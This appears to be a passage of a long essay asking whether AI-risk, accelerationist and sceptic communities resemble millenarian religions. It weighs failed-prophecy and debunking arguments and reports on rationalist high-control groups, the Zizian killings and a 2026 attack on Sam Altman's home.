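That "yet" matters a lot under Spiro's definition, because believers pray to a god they think already exists. Superintelligence doesn't exist, and the people who talk about it most expect engineers to build it out of chips and electricity. The AI company employee who hoped that a benevolent AI would rule humanity permanently comes closer to a religious attitude, since trusting an all-powerful ruler to be kind is a large part of many faiths. But most people concerned about AI risk want to control a superintelligence or keep anyone from building it, whereas a sect that expects the Second Coming would not normally try to prevent it.

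### Do ethicists and sceptics have a religion too?

AI ethics has fewer of these features. It has a founding text in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and Gebru's departure from Google gave it a story of persecution. It also makes strong moral demands, and Lazar complains that Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. But most ethicists want ordinary reforms, such as audits, better laws and fairer contracts, and don't expect a sudden transformation or promise paradise.

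Torres is an exception. They believe that any attempt to achieve the TESCREAL vision will end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome of the race for AGI would push our species aside and eliminate it. In this forecast, people with a wicked ideology bring about the end of the world. Torres's expectations are closer to Yudkowsky's than to those of a colleague who studies hiring software.

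The sceptics resemble a religious movement least, because their central belief is that nothing so dramatic is about to happen. They do have a favourite text, *AI as Normal Technology*, and they often treat their opponents as credulous. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, told the Associated Press that people who fear AI are often "detached from reality" because they absorbed too much science fiction when young. Religious writers often explain unbelievers' views in a similar way, by diagnosing their motives, but almost everyone in the AI debate does this to their opponents.

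### When the flying saucers didn't come

If the AI communities work like millenarian movements, they should respond similarly when a prediction fails. For decades people thought a study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had shown what happens then. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told her followers that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue believers by flying saucer the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. They expected members who had given up a lot for their belief, and had each other's support, to try harder to spread it when the prediction failed.

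*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that. After a night in which no saucers came, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned journalists away now telephoned them with the news. The psychologists explained that recruiting others relieved the discomfort of holding a belief that events had contradicted. A year later Festinger published his theory of this discomfort, cognitive dissonance.

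*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time, and concludes that the book's main claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent the prophecy to editors, and a magazine printed it. Martin had annoyed the local police by preaching to high-school students. The psychologists' own notes describe followers trying hard to persuade visiting teenagers that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

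The researchers also helped to create the events they were studying. Martin believed that Riecken, "Brother Henry", had a special spiritual rank. On the night the aliens failed to arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the flood. Another observer faked messages from space. Afterwards the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

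Kelly has put the documents online, so others can check his reading. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment and pays too little attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Kelly doesn't count that commitment because he considers only belief in the specific prophecy. Both can be right, since the group broke up while its leaders kept most of their worldview. Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which seems to back away from the prophecy without admitting it was wrong.

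In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of Kelly's paper, a commenter defends the theory in another way, arguing that Festinger and his colleagues are a better example of it than Martin was. The commenter says they saw their own prediction fail, misreported the result and then converted much of their profession.

*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group, and that scholars overestimate survival because dead groups are harder to find. The evidence mostly supports this. Studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses generally found that a failed prediction weakened conviction or recruitment. *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists* (Dawson, 1999) concludes that many groups survive, but it counts among the survivors a Canadian group that its own source described as defunct. Groups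 do better when their prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one leader's revelations.

### How AI forecasters handle being wrong

AI forecasters seldom face a single night when their prediction clearly fails, as Martin did, because they usually spread their predictions over many years. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 isn't clearly wrong if it hasn't arrived by 2031. But some forecasts have been specific enough to check.

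People in these communities have checked Kurzweil's predictions, which believers in a prophecy don't usually do. Kurzweil graded his own 1999 predictions for 2009 and gave himself 86%. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, then asked volunteers from LessWrong to grade them, and they judged fewer than half to be right.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five or perhaps ten years. In 2025, with radiologists still in demand, he said he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Religious groups often defend a missed date in the same way, though Hinton admitted the mistake.

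Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that he now expected the crucial developments in *AI 2027* around 2030. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It took longer across the industry, but about 18 months later even Arvind Narayanan accepted that many companies had reached that point. A forecast that comes true late weakens the comparison with Martin, whose predicted flood never came.

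Forecasters have also responded sensibly to some successful predictions. In early 2022 Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. When it happened, Yudkowsky could claim modest credit for having thought it about twice as likely, but the result did not vindicate his views on extinction.

Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Later models answered such questions easily, but LeCun still regarded language models as a dead end. He had other arguments for that view, just as people worried about AI risk have other arguments for theirs when a predicted date passes without the event. Accelerationists rarely predict dates, which protects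 them from this kind of embarrassment.

The central claim of people concerned about AI risk is also hard to disprove. Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, but decline to say when. Within two years of her failed flood prediction, Martin was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour. She retreated to that position, whereas their claim was always conditional, but the passing of a date cannot prove either claim wrong.

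### Where the comparison fits

Cohn's five conditions separate the camps better than a general impression of religiosity does.

| Cohn's condition | The concerned | Accelerationists | Leaders who promise abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faithful are saved together | No, everyone shares one fate | No, growth benefits everyone | No, everyone benefits |
| It happens on earth | Yes | Yes, and later in space | Yes |
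| It comes soon | Often | Often | Yes |
| It makes life perfect | Only if alignment succeeds | Some in e/acc think so, Andreessen doesn't | Nearly |
| Supernatural powers help | No | No | No |

The comparison best fits people who expect a wonderful new world soon, such as Kurzweil and parts of e/acc. It also partly fits the rationalists, who have built a moral community with rituals around the fate of humanity. The belief that opponents most often call religious, the fear that AI will kill everyone, fits least well because it offers believers no reward or special protection.

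It also misses how these people argue. Martin's followers depended on messages that only she could receive, whereas a sceptic who doubts METR's latest report can read its methods, complain about the redactions and run a different test.

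## Does a resemblance to religion count against the beliefs?

The fear that AI will kill everyone is a poor fit for a strict definition of millenarianism, but many people still find the likeness suspicious. Ryan Briggs explained why on the Effective Altruism Forum, using the example of a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years and perhaps in 20. The man says that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare properly and will all die if they don't. Briggs thought that most arguments for large investments in alignment research have the same form. He gave such arguments almost no weight, because humanity has heard many of them and all have been wrong so far.

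With the step that people usually leave out, the argument is:

1. Predictions of the apocalypse have a long record of failure.
2. The prediction that AI will cause an existential catastrophe has the same form.
3. A prediction deserves about as much credence as the record of similar predictions suggests.
4. So the prediction about AI deserves very little credence.

### The record

Ben Landau-Taylor gives a secular version of the first premise in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He argues that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation began just after the First World War. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. That war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War had killed with pikes and muskets. Later generations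 expected fallout to make the planet lifeless, overpopulation to cause mass starvation in the 1970s, and industry to use up the world's metals. Landau-Taylor thinks people give an apocalypse 20 or 30 years to arrive and then lose interest.

That is a bad record, but the predictions didn't all fail in the same way. Baldwin was right that air forces would bomb cities but wrong about how much the bombing would achieve. Nobody knows what a full-scale nuclear war would do, because there hasn't been one. Air and rivers in rich countries got cleaner partly because governments passed laws in the 1970s, when many people feared that pollution would poison the world. If a warning helps prevent a disaster, the disaster's absence isn't evidence that the warning was foolish. Landau-Taylor also accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, which makes the older failed predictions less comforting.

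In *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, another essay on the forum, a student of philosophy and religious studies added the failures of AI researchers to the list. The Lighthill report of 1973 found British researchers disappointed after 25 years of high hopes. Japan put $850 million into its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1981 and ended in 1992 with disappointing results. But these researchers had promised useful machines, so their failure is weak evidence against people who warn of dangerous ones. More recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress, as the superforecasters did with the Mathematical Olympiad. When a reader gave other examples, such as AI's victory at the board game Go in 2016, the student agreed that they made AI risk somewhat more credible.

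### No one survives to record a correct forecast

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record of such forecasts can contain only failures, however dangerous the world is. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs, concludes that "doomsday preachers may be great at their job". It relies on the "anthropic shadow", a term from a paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for the catastrophes that people can't find in their own past because nobody would have survived them.

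Suppose humanity has faced 20 possible causes of extinction, and you think it equally likely that all 20 were harmless and that each had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity was certain to survive in the first case and had about a 12% chance in the second (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). If survival counts as ordinary evidence, your confidence that the dangers were harmless should rise from 50% to 89%. People who believe in the anthropic shadow say it should stay at 50%, because anyone alive to ask the question will see 20 survivals either way.

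One reader of the reply objected with an example. Someone tosses a biased coin hundreds of times and, if it ever lands heads, may paint a blue tile red. People whose tile is still blue will have had fewer heads than average, but they should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads. The author answered that people can see a red tile but can't see anything once they are dead. The reader didn't understand why this should change the calculation. Thomas (2024) also argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that unobservable catastrophes don't bias estimates based on the historical record.

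Even if the shadow is real, it hides only total extinction. A famine that killed a billion people in the 1970s or the collapse of Europe in an air war would have left plenty of witnesses, so most of Landau-Taylor's examples still count as failed predictions. The shadow also removes at most one reason to feel safe, without giving anyone a positive reason to expect a catastrophe.

### Is it the same kind of prediction?

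The student accepted that some predictions of disaster could be credible, but thought anyone making one had to show how it differs from earlier predictions of the end times and why the difference makes it credible. Evangelicals who expect the world to end soon rely on the Bible, which has no record of accurate forecasts, while climate scientists rely on models that others can check. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and 10 matched the observed rate. The student thought AI risk was closer to the evangelical case because it lacks comparable data and involves a sudden break in history.

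Readers of the essay disagreed. One who had worked on climate for almost ten years said that environmentalism has a strong apocalyptic streak too. This reader also thought the comparison was unfair, because many predictions about the speed of AI progress have come true, just as climate scientists' intermediate predictions have, and the apocalypse itself hasn't arrived in either case. Another reader pointed out that scientists proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before temperatures rose, and that Einstein predicted gravitational waves about a century before anyone detected them. A theory can be right before there are data to confirm it. But physicists could work out exactly what to look for from Einstein's equations, and there are no such equations for an AI takeover.

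In a comment on the reply to his post, Briggs wrote that he still thinks the match between AI risk and messianic prophecy is "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". But he also praised an explanation by another user, Jason Wagner. Wagner suggested that the danger may be real but so strange that nobody knows how to describe it, and people fall back on the Christian stories they already know. In that case the resemblance comes from the description and is little evidence about the danger, just as plagues were real even though people described them as divine punishment.

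A more important difference is that outsiders can check written reasoning but not a private revelation. Landau-Taylor complains that forecasters jump from the claim that a catastrophe is possible to the claim that it is near, and then use graphs to make the jump look rigorous. One of his examples is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, which assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. He could criticise this assumption because Cotra had written it down.

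### What should AI be compared with?

The third premise relies on a respectable method, which is to predict a case from how similar cases turned out. Forecasters call those similar cases a reference class. If a student handed in her last three essays a day before the deadline, she will probably hand in the next one a day early too, even if she plans to finish a week early. The method works for essays because the next essay is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other.

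AI could belong to several reference classes, and they give very different answers.

| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies that the world will end | All failed | Almost no danger |
| Specialists' warnings about a new weapon or disease | Some came true | It depends on the evidence |
| Societies that met invaders with much better technology | Often a disaster for the weaker side | Serious danger |
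| Predictions that life will go on as before | Often wrong | Large changes of some kind |

One reader pointed out to Briggs that a sensible Aztec in 1519 might have dismissed reports of strangers on the coast because priests were always predicting disaster and had always been wrong. Briggs replied that he meant only claims that a godlike being is coming who will bring heaven if people do the right things and death if they don't. But no earlier claim of that kind was about something that large companies were openly trying to build.

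Rationalists call this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". One way to end it is to ask why the earlier predictions failed and whether the same cause applies again. Religious prophets failed because no god had told them the date, but people who extrapolate from tests of AI systems don't rely on revelation. Landau-Taylor's secular forecasters failed partly because they treated possible disasters as imminent and partly because the public enjoys such stories. AI forecasters could easily make the same mistake, so his examples are a better warning than Briggs's.

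Even if every past prophecy of doom has failed, that doesn't justify giving the next one a probability of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule by which something that has failed to happen n times has a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening next time. After 100 failed prophecies, the next would have about a 1% chance of coming true. The rule treats all the cases as alike, which is doubtful here, but a 1% chance of extinction would still justify a lot of effort to prevent it.

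### Where a belief comes from

Some critics ignore the record and ask why people believe in AI risk. They suggest, for example, that programmers who have lost their religion need a new apocalypse. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it.

Philosophers mostly discuss such arguments in connection with morality. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* describes one by Richard Joyce, who argues that evolution shaped people's moral beliefs. Natural selection favors practical success rather than accuracy, and the explanation of how the beliefs arose "nowhere presupposes that the beliefs in question are true". If Joyce is right, people would have had these beliefs even if nothing were right or wrong.

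Debunking AI risk in this way requires a cause that would have made people afraid whether or not AI was dangerous. A longing for religion might be such a cause, but it doesn't explain why so many more people became afraid after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, unless they were also reacting to what the systems could do. It also doesn't obviously explain why Hinton began to warn about neural networks after working on them for decades.

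Beliefs can also have more than one cause. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that a purely causal explanation of a belief is incomplete if good reasons also helped to produce it, as they do in mathematics. A child may believe that 7 × 8 is 56 because she wants to please her teacher, but the teacher taught her that answer because it is correct.

A successful debunking argument would show only that people lack good reason for their belief. Concluding that the belief is false would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin alone. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) illustrates this with smoking bans. When Western countries considered bans, the tobacco industry pointed out that Nazi Germany had had one. That history was irrelevant because overwhelming independent evidence showed that smoking is harmful.

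Origins matter more when you can't check the belief for yourself. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People can't follow its whole search for a good move, so they rely on their knowledge of how the program works when they trust its advice. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* defends arguments that start from the best explanation of a belief and conclude that the belief is probably true. If ten people come into a shop and say that it's raining, the best explanation is that it is. If you then learn that nine of them heard it from the tenth, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

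How much the religious resemblance matters therefore depends on how far someone relies on the judgement of AI safety researchers. A government minister who believes AI is dangerous because those researchers say so should worry if their community looks like a sect. A computer scientist who has worked through the arguments and test results herself can mostly ignore the resemblance.

### How much should the resemblance change your mind?

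The student was 95% sure that the religious parallel exists and should make AI risk at least somewhat less credible, but didn't know by how much. Bayes' theorem can help estimate the amount. Suppose you start by giving AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the next century. You then learn that the people who warn about it look religious.

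P(danger if religious look) = P(danger) × P(look if danger) ÷ [P(danger) × P(look if danger) + P(no danger) × P(look if no danger)]

The table shows two illustrative cases.

| Chance of the religious look if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Calculation | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.81) | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.81) | 3.6% |

Only the ratio between the two chances matters. In the first case they are nearly equal, which would make sense if most people who believed in a real threat of extinction behaved the same way. Astronomers who had found a huge asteroid heading for Earth would also talk about the end of the world, give up other work and urge everyone to read their papers.

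The second case assumes that people who warn of imaginary dangers look religious three times as often as people who warn of real ones. To show this, someone would have to collect many past warnings and decide which movements looked religious before checking which warnings were correct. Otherwise, they might call a movement religious because it turned out to be wrong. I know of no such tally, and Landau-Taylor's list doesn't provide one because he chose popular fears that didn't come true.

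The ratio also depends on which features count as "religious". Moral urgency and shared texts are common among people who are right. Secret sources of knowledge, or a ban on mentioning the leader's failed predictions, should be much rarer among them. People concerned about AI risk show many features of the first kind and few of the second, so a figure near 9% seems more reasonable for someone who has studied the arguments. Someone who relies entirely on what the community says could defend a lower figure.

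If you chose a starting probability of 10% after allowing for centuries of failed prophecies, lowering it again because AI risk resembles them counts the same evidence twice. It would also be double counting to treat pledges, founding texts and winter ceremonies as three independent signs, because close communities tend to have all three. The second and third add much less than the first. Treating them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of one third, would lower the 10% too far, to 0.4%.

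### The same test for optimists and sceptics

Promises of a technological paradise have a poor record too. Landau-Taylor mentions that Benjamin Franklin saw early hot air balloons and hoped that air power would convince rulers of "the folly of wars". The disappointments of the Lighthill report and the Fifth Generation project are further examples. Optimists can't explain this record by appealing to an anthropic shadow, because if any of the promised utopias had arrived, people would have been around to observe it.

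If resembling a religion is a reason to doubt a belief, it should count most against the beliefs of Kurzweil and parts of e/acc, whose hopes are closest to those of a millenarian movement. Their hopes are also open to a debunking argument, because people who don't want to die may expect AI to cure ageing whether or not it can. Andreessen can't dismiss his opponents as an "apocalypse cult" on these grounds without casting doubt on his own manifesto.

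Confident dismissal of the danger also has a suspicious origin. Everyone alive has survived every danger so far, so people would feel reassured by experience even if the next danger were deadly. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* calls this wearing "alive-tinted glasses". If Thomas is right, past survival is still evidence that past dangers were small, but humanity has never shared the planet with a machine cleverer than itself. *Memetic Judo #1* calls the argument from failed prophecies valid but weak, and notes that predictions of no change often fail too. Its example is the number of horses and mules in the United States, animals that new technology made far less useful.

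Many sceptics have better arguments than this. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control, and those reasons would be just as good if nobody had ever predicted an apocalypse. A debunking argument also does little to undermine ethicists' measurements of errors in facial recognition, because anyone can repeat the test. But the record of failed apocalyptic predictions bears as much on Torres's forecast that pursuing the TESCREAL vision will end in extinction as it does on Yudkowsky's forecast.

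The original argument still gives good reason to distrust confident dates and to ask for the missing steps. Landau-Taylor himself says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he wants a full argument for why a disaster that is possible in principle is likely to happen soon. Optimists who promise a cure for most diseases within a decade should provide the same kind of argument. So should sceptics who put the risk at zero, since the failures of earlier prophets can't justify a number that low.

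## When have these communities produced high-control groups or violence?

A few small groups around the rationalist community have seriously harmed their members, and investigators have linked one of them to six deaths. In the AI debate, though, people mostly use "cult" as an insult. A high-control group governs its members' beliefs, relationships and daily life to a harmful degree. The fullest insider account of such groups is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) by Ozy Brennan, the rationalist who objected to the TESCREAL thesis.

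Brennan interviewed ten people associated with the groups, including Brennan's former partners and clients. These ties produced frank answers, but they also mean Brennan is not neutral. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together. They also practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was only annoyed with their partner that day might report not loving them and end the relationship.

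The theory didn't explain everything, so researchers turned to bodywork and other fringe practices. They used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass subconsciously between people, and many came to believe the occult was real. According to Brennan, researchers had to work around each other's beliefs about demons even to decide who would pick up the groceries. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought with occult rituals.

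People who had been at Leverage told Brennan that no single person was to blame. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks that her own sessions had caused. Leverage consisted of many small teams, and some stayed fairly normal. A team that worked on a cryptocurrency did better than those that spent ten hours at a time examining each other's minds.

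### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

In 2021 Zoe Curzi published an account of her time at Leverage, which prompted Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, to write *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clearer thinking. Taylor wrote that she had said little publicly before, largely out of fear. She disagreed with a commenter who had just praised established rationalist communities for having norms that prevent what happened at Leverage. She described severe mental health problems, which she linked partly to secrecy at work and talk of AI destroying the world.

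The blogger Scott Alexander replied that she had left out the real cause, the influence of one man in the community. Yudkowsky and others called the omission misleading. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor reports that her post had a score above 200 before Alexander's comment and 61 some time after it, while the comment reached 382. The votes show whom LessWrong readers believed, but some had friends at the two organisations, and few could know what had made her ill.

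Other replies were mixed. A commenter writing as her former employer praised her research and thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Several people who had worked with CFAR said they had seen nothing like what the worst claims in the discussion described. One guessed that an outsider would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by life at MIRI or CFAR. These accounts can all be honest, since people often experience the same workplace very differently.

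### The Zizians

The Zizians get their nickname from Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, whom the authorities describe as their leader. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes them as young computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. When the report appeared in February 2026, seven of them were in jail in three states and none had gone to trial. Six people had died, including two members of the group.

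The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* summarises the California cases, in which a landlord, Curtis Lind, was attacked in 2022 and killed in January 2025. Lind was the main witness against the people charged with the 2022 attack.

| Event | Who died | Who faces charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, California, 2022 | A member of the group | Two members | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
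| Shooting in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Murder charges in June 2026; she had earlier denied involvement |
| Killing of Lind, California, January 2025 | Lind | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Shooting in Vermont, January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut | Not guilty plea; she could face the death penalty |

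Michelle Zajko said in a 2025 letter that the authorities had falsely accused her of killing her parents, according to CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania*. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that the district attorney admitted he had no "smoking gun". He was relying on accumulated evidence, including shell casings and text messages, and did not know who her alleged accomplices were.

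In Vermont, prosecutors say that Youngblut opened fire without warning after border agents stopped her car, and that agents then killed Bauckholt as he tried to draw a gun. Her lawyers question this account, claiming that the agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid and had decided to remove the pair from the car by force (NEPM, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). The case has moved slowly. At a September hearing, the first in more than a year, the judge promised closer supervision and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

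LaSota faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, to which she has pleaded not guilty. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported on 12 November 2026 that she would represent herself. Even Andy Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a hostile account that links the group to eight deaths, acknowledges that prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings. It also reports that Maryland's own gun case against her stopped in August, and that Daniel Blank, whom police arrested with her, has been out on bond since February.

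### Brennan's explanations

According to Brennan, Yudkowsky's early essays, the Sequences, implicitly promise that learning to think better will make readers happy and successful, and admit them to a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Some readers therefore arrive hoping that a trustworthy authority will perfect them and give them a role in a grand plan. Yudkowsky has shown little interest in being that authority, but others may volunteer.

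The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were also especially likely to join. Brennan's explanation is that their families often cut them off and a group can feel like a refuge. People with nowhere else to go find it harder to object or leave.

Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even if this breaks the rules. Brennan credits both for rationalists' early and correct views on COVID-19. But ordinary behaviour has the advantage that many people have already tried it, and someone who rejects both convention and expert opinion has fewer ways to notice a mistake. Taylor told Brennan that some rationalists still "outsource their thinking to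 others, but not to the typical authorities".

Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the groups' beliefs themselves did the damage, whereas academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as excuses for a leader's control. Brennan says that the Zizians had argued for years for an unusual decision theory (a theory of how to make choices) under which a person should always escalate when threatened. This resembles deterrence, because nobody wants to threaten someone who is certain to fight back. But deterrence works only if the other side knows about the policy, and a border agent who stops a car doesn't know that the driver follows it.

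This explanation is uncertain because Brennan found no former Zizians to interview and courts have not yet established what happened. The best evidence that ideas mattered is that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

Another cause is long, tense conversation about psychology and the group's own feelings. When Brennan asked people what they had done all day, members of harmful groups described years of emotional crisis, or ten-hour discussions of what it meant that someone had eaten the last chip. People from healthier groups had learned to drive, found programming jobs or written posts. People discussing each other's hidden motives have no external test of whether they are right, as a programmer does when running a program.

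Consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong, can justify almost any sacrifice if the stakes are high enough. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, persuaded some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so it seemed they should spend whatever time and money it took to help him. The threat of extinction from AI raises the stakes further. Many people who fear it lack the skills for AI research or policy, so some attach themselves to any project that might help, or spend their days trying to repair their own minds so that they can be useful.

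Finally, isolation cuts members off from people who might object. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated each other, and the organisation handled their meals, transport and mail. Other rationalists expected them to justify Leverage at parties, so they went to fewer, which isolated them further. Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to stay friends with anyone who joins a worrying group.

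### Did fear of AI cause the harm?

Brennan's article also describes Benton House, the first rationalist group house, where members believed just as sincerely that the future depended on them. One member, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed, and got out of bed partly because he thought the future of the universe required him to learn programming. He recovered, and now works as a programmer and donates to charity.

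| | Leverage | Black Lotus | Zizians | Benton House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members thought they had a part in saving the world | Yes | Mainly through their leader | Yes | Yes |
| One person held much of the power | No | Yes | Disputed | No sign of it |
| Life revolved around members' minds and motives | In the worst teams | Yes | Probably | No |
| Members lost touch with critics | Often | Partly | Yes | No sign of it |

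The healthy group also believed the world was at stake, so that belief can't be enough to cause harm by itself. A powerful leader wasn't necessary, since Leverage didn't have one. Inward-looking talk and the loss of outside critics fit the pattern better, but four groups described by one writer are far too few to establish what causes the harm.

The Zizians' alleged victims were a landlord, a married couple and a border agent, which also doesn't suggest a campaign about AI. AI was only one of the group's radical causes. Fear of extinction may still have made small conflicts seem momentous. Someone familiar with the group told Brennan that it offered "a story in which they matter", and in which doing strange things seemed justified.

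### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Fear of AI played a much more direct role in an attack on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, travelled to San Francisco, set fire to an outer gate at Sam Altman's home and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026), prosecutors say a document he was carrying warned of humanity's "impending extinction", threatened Altman and encouraged others to attack further targets.

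In May, the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the judge at the hearing granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation. Afterwards the lawyer said that he had been having a mental health crisis and had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. In El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026), she calls the case a property crime at most, while an FBI official calls the attack planned and targeted.

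Illness and belief may both have contributed. Moreno-Gama had called himself an "AI safetyist" on a podcast in January and cited Yudkowsky's influence, according to Religion News Service. He had also mused on an anti-AI chat server about violence against technology leaders. But he lived far from the Bay Area's group houses, and Brennan's warnings about shared housing and ten-hour conversations don't seem to apply to him.

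People concerned about AI risk overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", but also partly blamed accelerationists. On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote that people who preach for an "apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility for violence committed by their followers", and added a photograph of the cult leader Charles Manson. Altman suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* might have played a part, but he responded much more generously than Andreessen, writing that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

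Andreessen's legal claim is weak. American law generally protects speech unless the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and a book that predicts extinction doesn't meet that test. The comparison with Manson is worse, because Manson directed his followers to kill people, whereas Yudkowsky tells his readers to seek laws and treaties. His remark about bombing a rogue data centre was about governments enforcing an agreement, although an unstable reader could easily misunderstand it.

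People who tell a large audience that a few companies are about to kill everyone's children can expect that someone may eventually consider violence, even if they never recommend it. They therefore have a duty to say plainly and often that violence is wrong, and to explain why it would fail. Attacking one executive wouldn't stop his company, let alone its competitors, and it would make a treaty harder to win. But the same duty applies to Andreessen, whose manifesto compares delaying AI to murder. A reader who took that literally could conclude that regulators are murderers.

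Belief in the danger is also a very weak predictor of who will become violent. Most voters in the Cobb County Courier's poll held this belief, and almost none of them will ever attack anyone.

### How unusual are these cases?

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and murder happen everywhere, but they attract more attention when they are linked to a set of ideas.

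Whether killings linked to rationalists are unusually common depends heavily on how many rationalists there are, and nobody keeps a membership list. If the community had 10,000 members for ten years, the American murder rate of roughly six per 100,000 people a year would imply about six killings. With 2,000 members, it would imply about one. Four people from outside the group died in the Zizian cases, which could be ordinary or alarming depending on the community size assumed. Well-educated programmers presumably kill less often than average, which makes the figure look worse. But all four deaths are linked to one small group, so they are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

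There is no good base rate for high-control groups in comparable movements either. *The cult deficit*, an essay on the EA Forum, includes the investor Peter Thiel's claim that America has fewer "crazy cults" than it used to, because fewer people take unorthodox ideas seriously. If he is right, half a dozen odd groups in one community would stand out more. Researchers would have to count such groups in other close communities, including the Bay Area's many therapy and self-improvement circles, to show whether rationalists have more of them.

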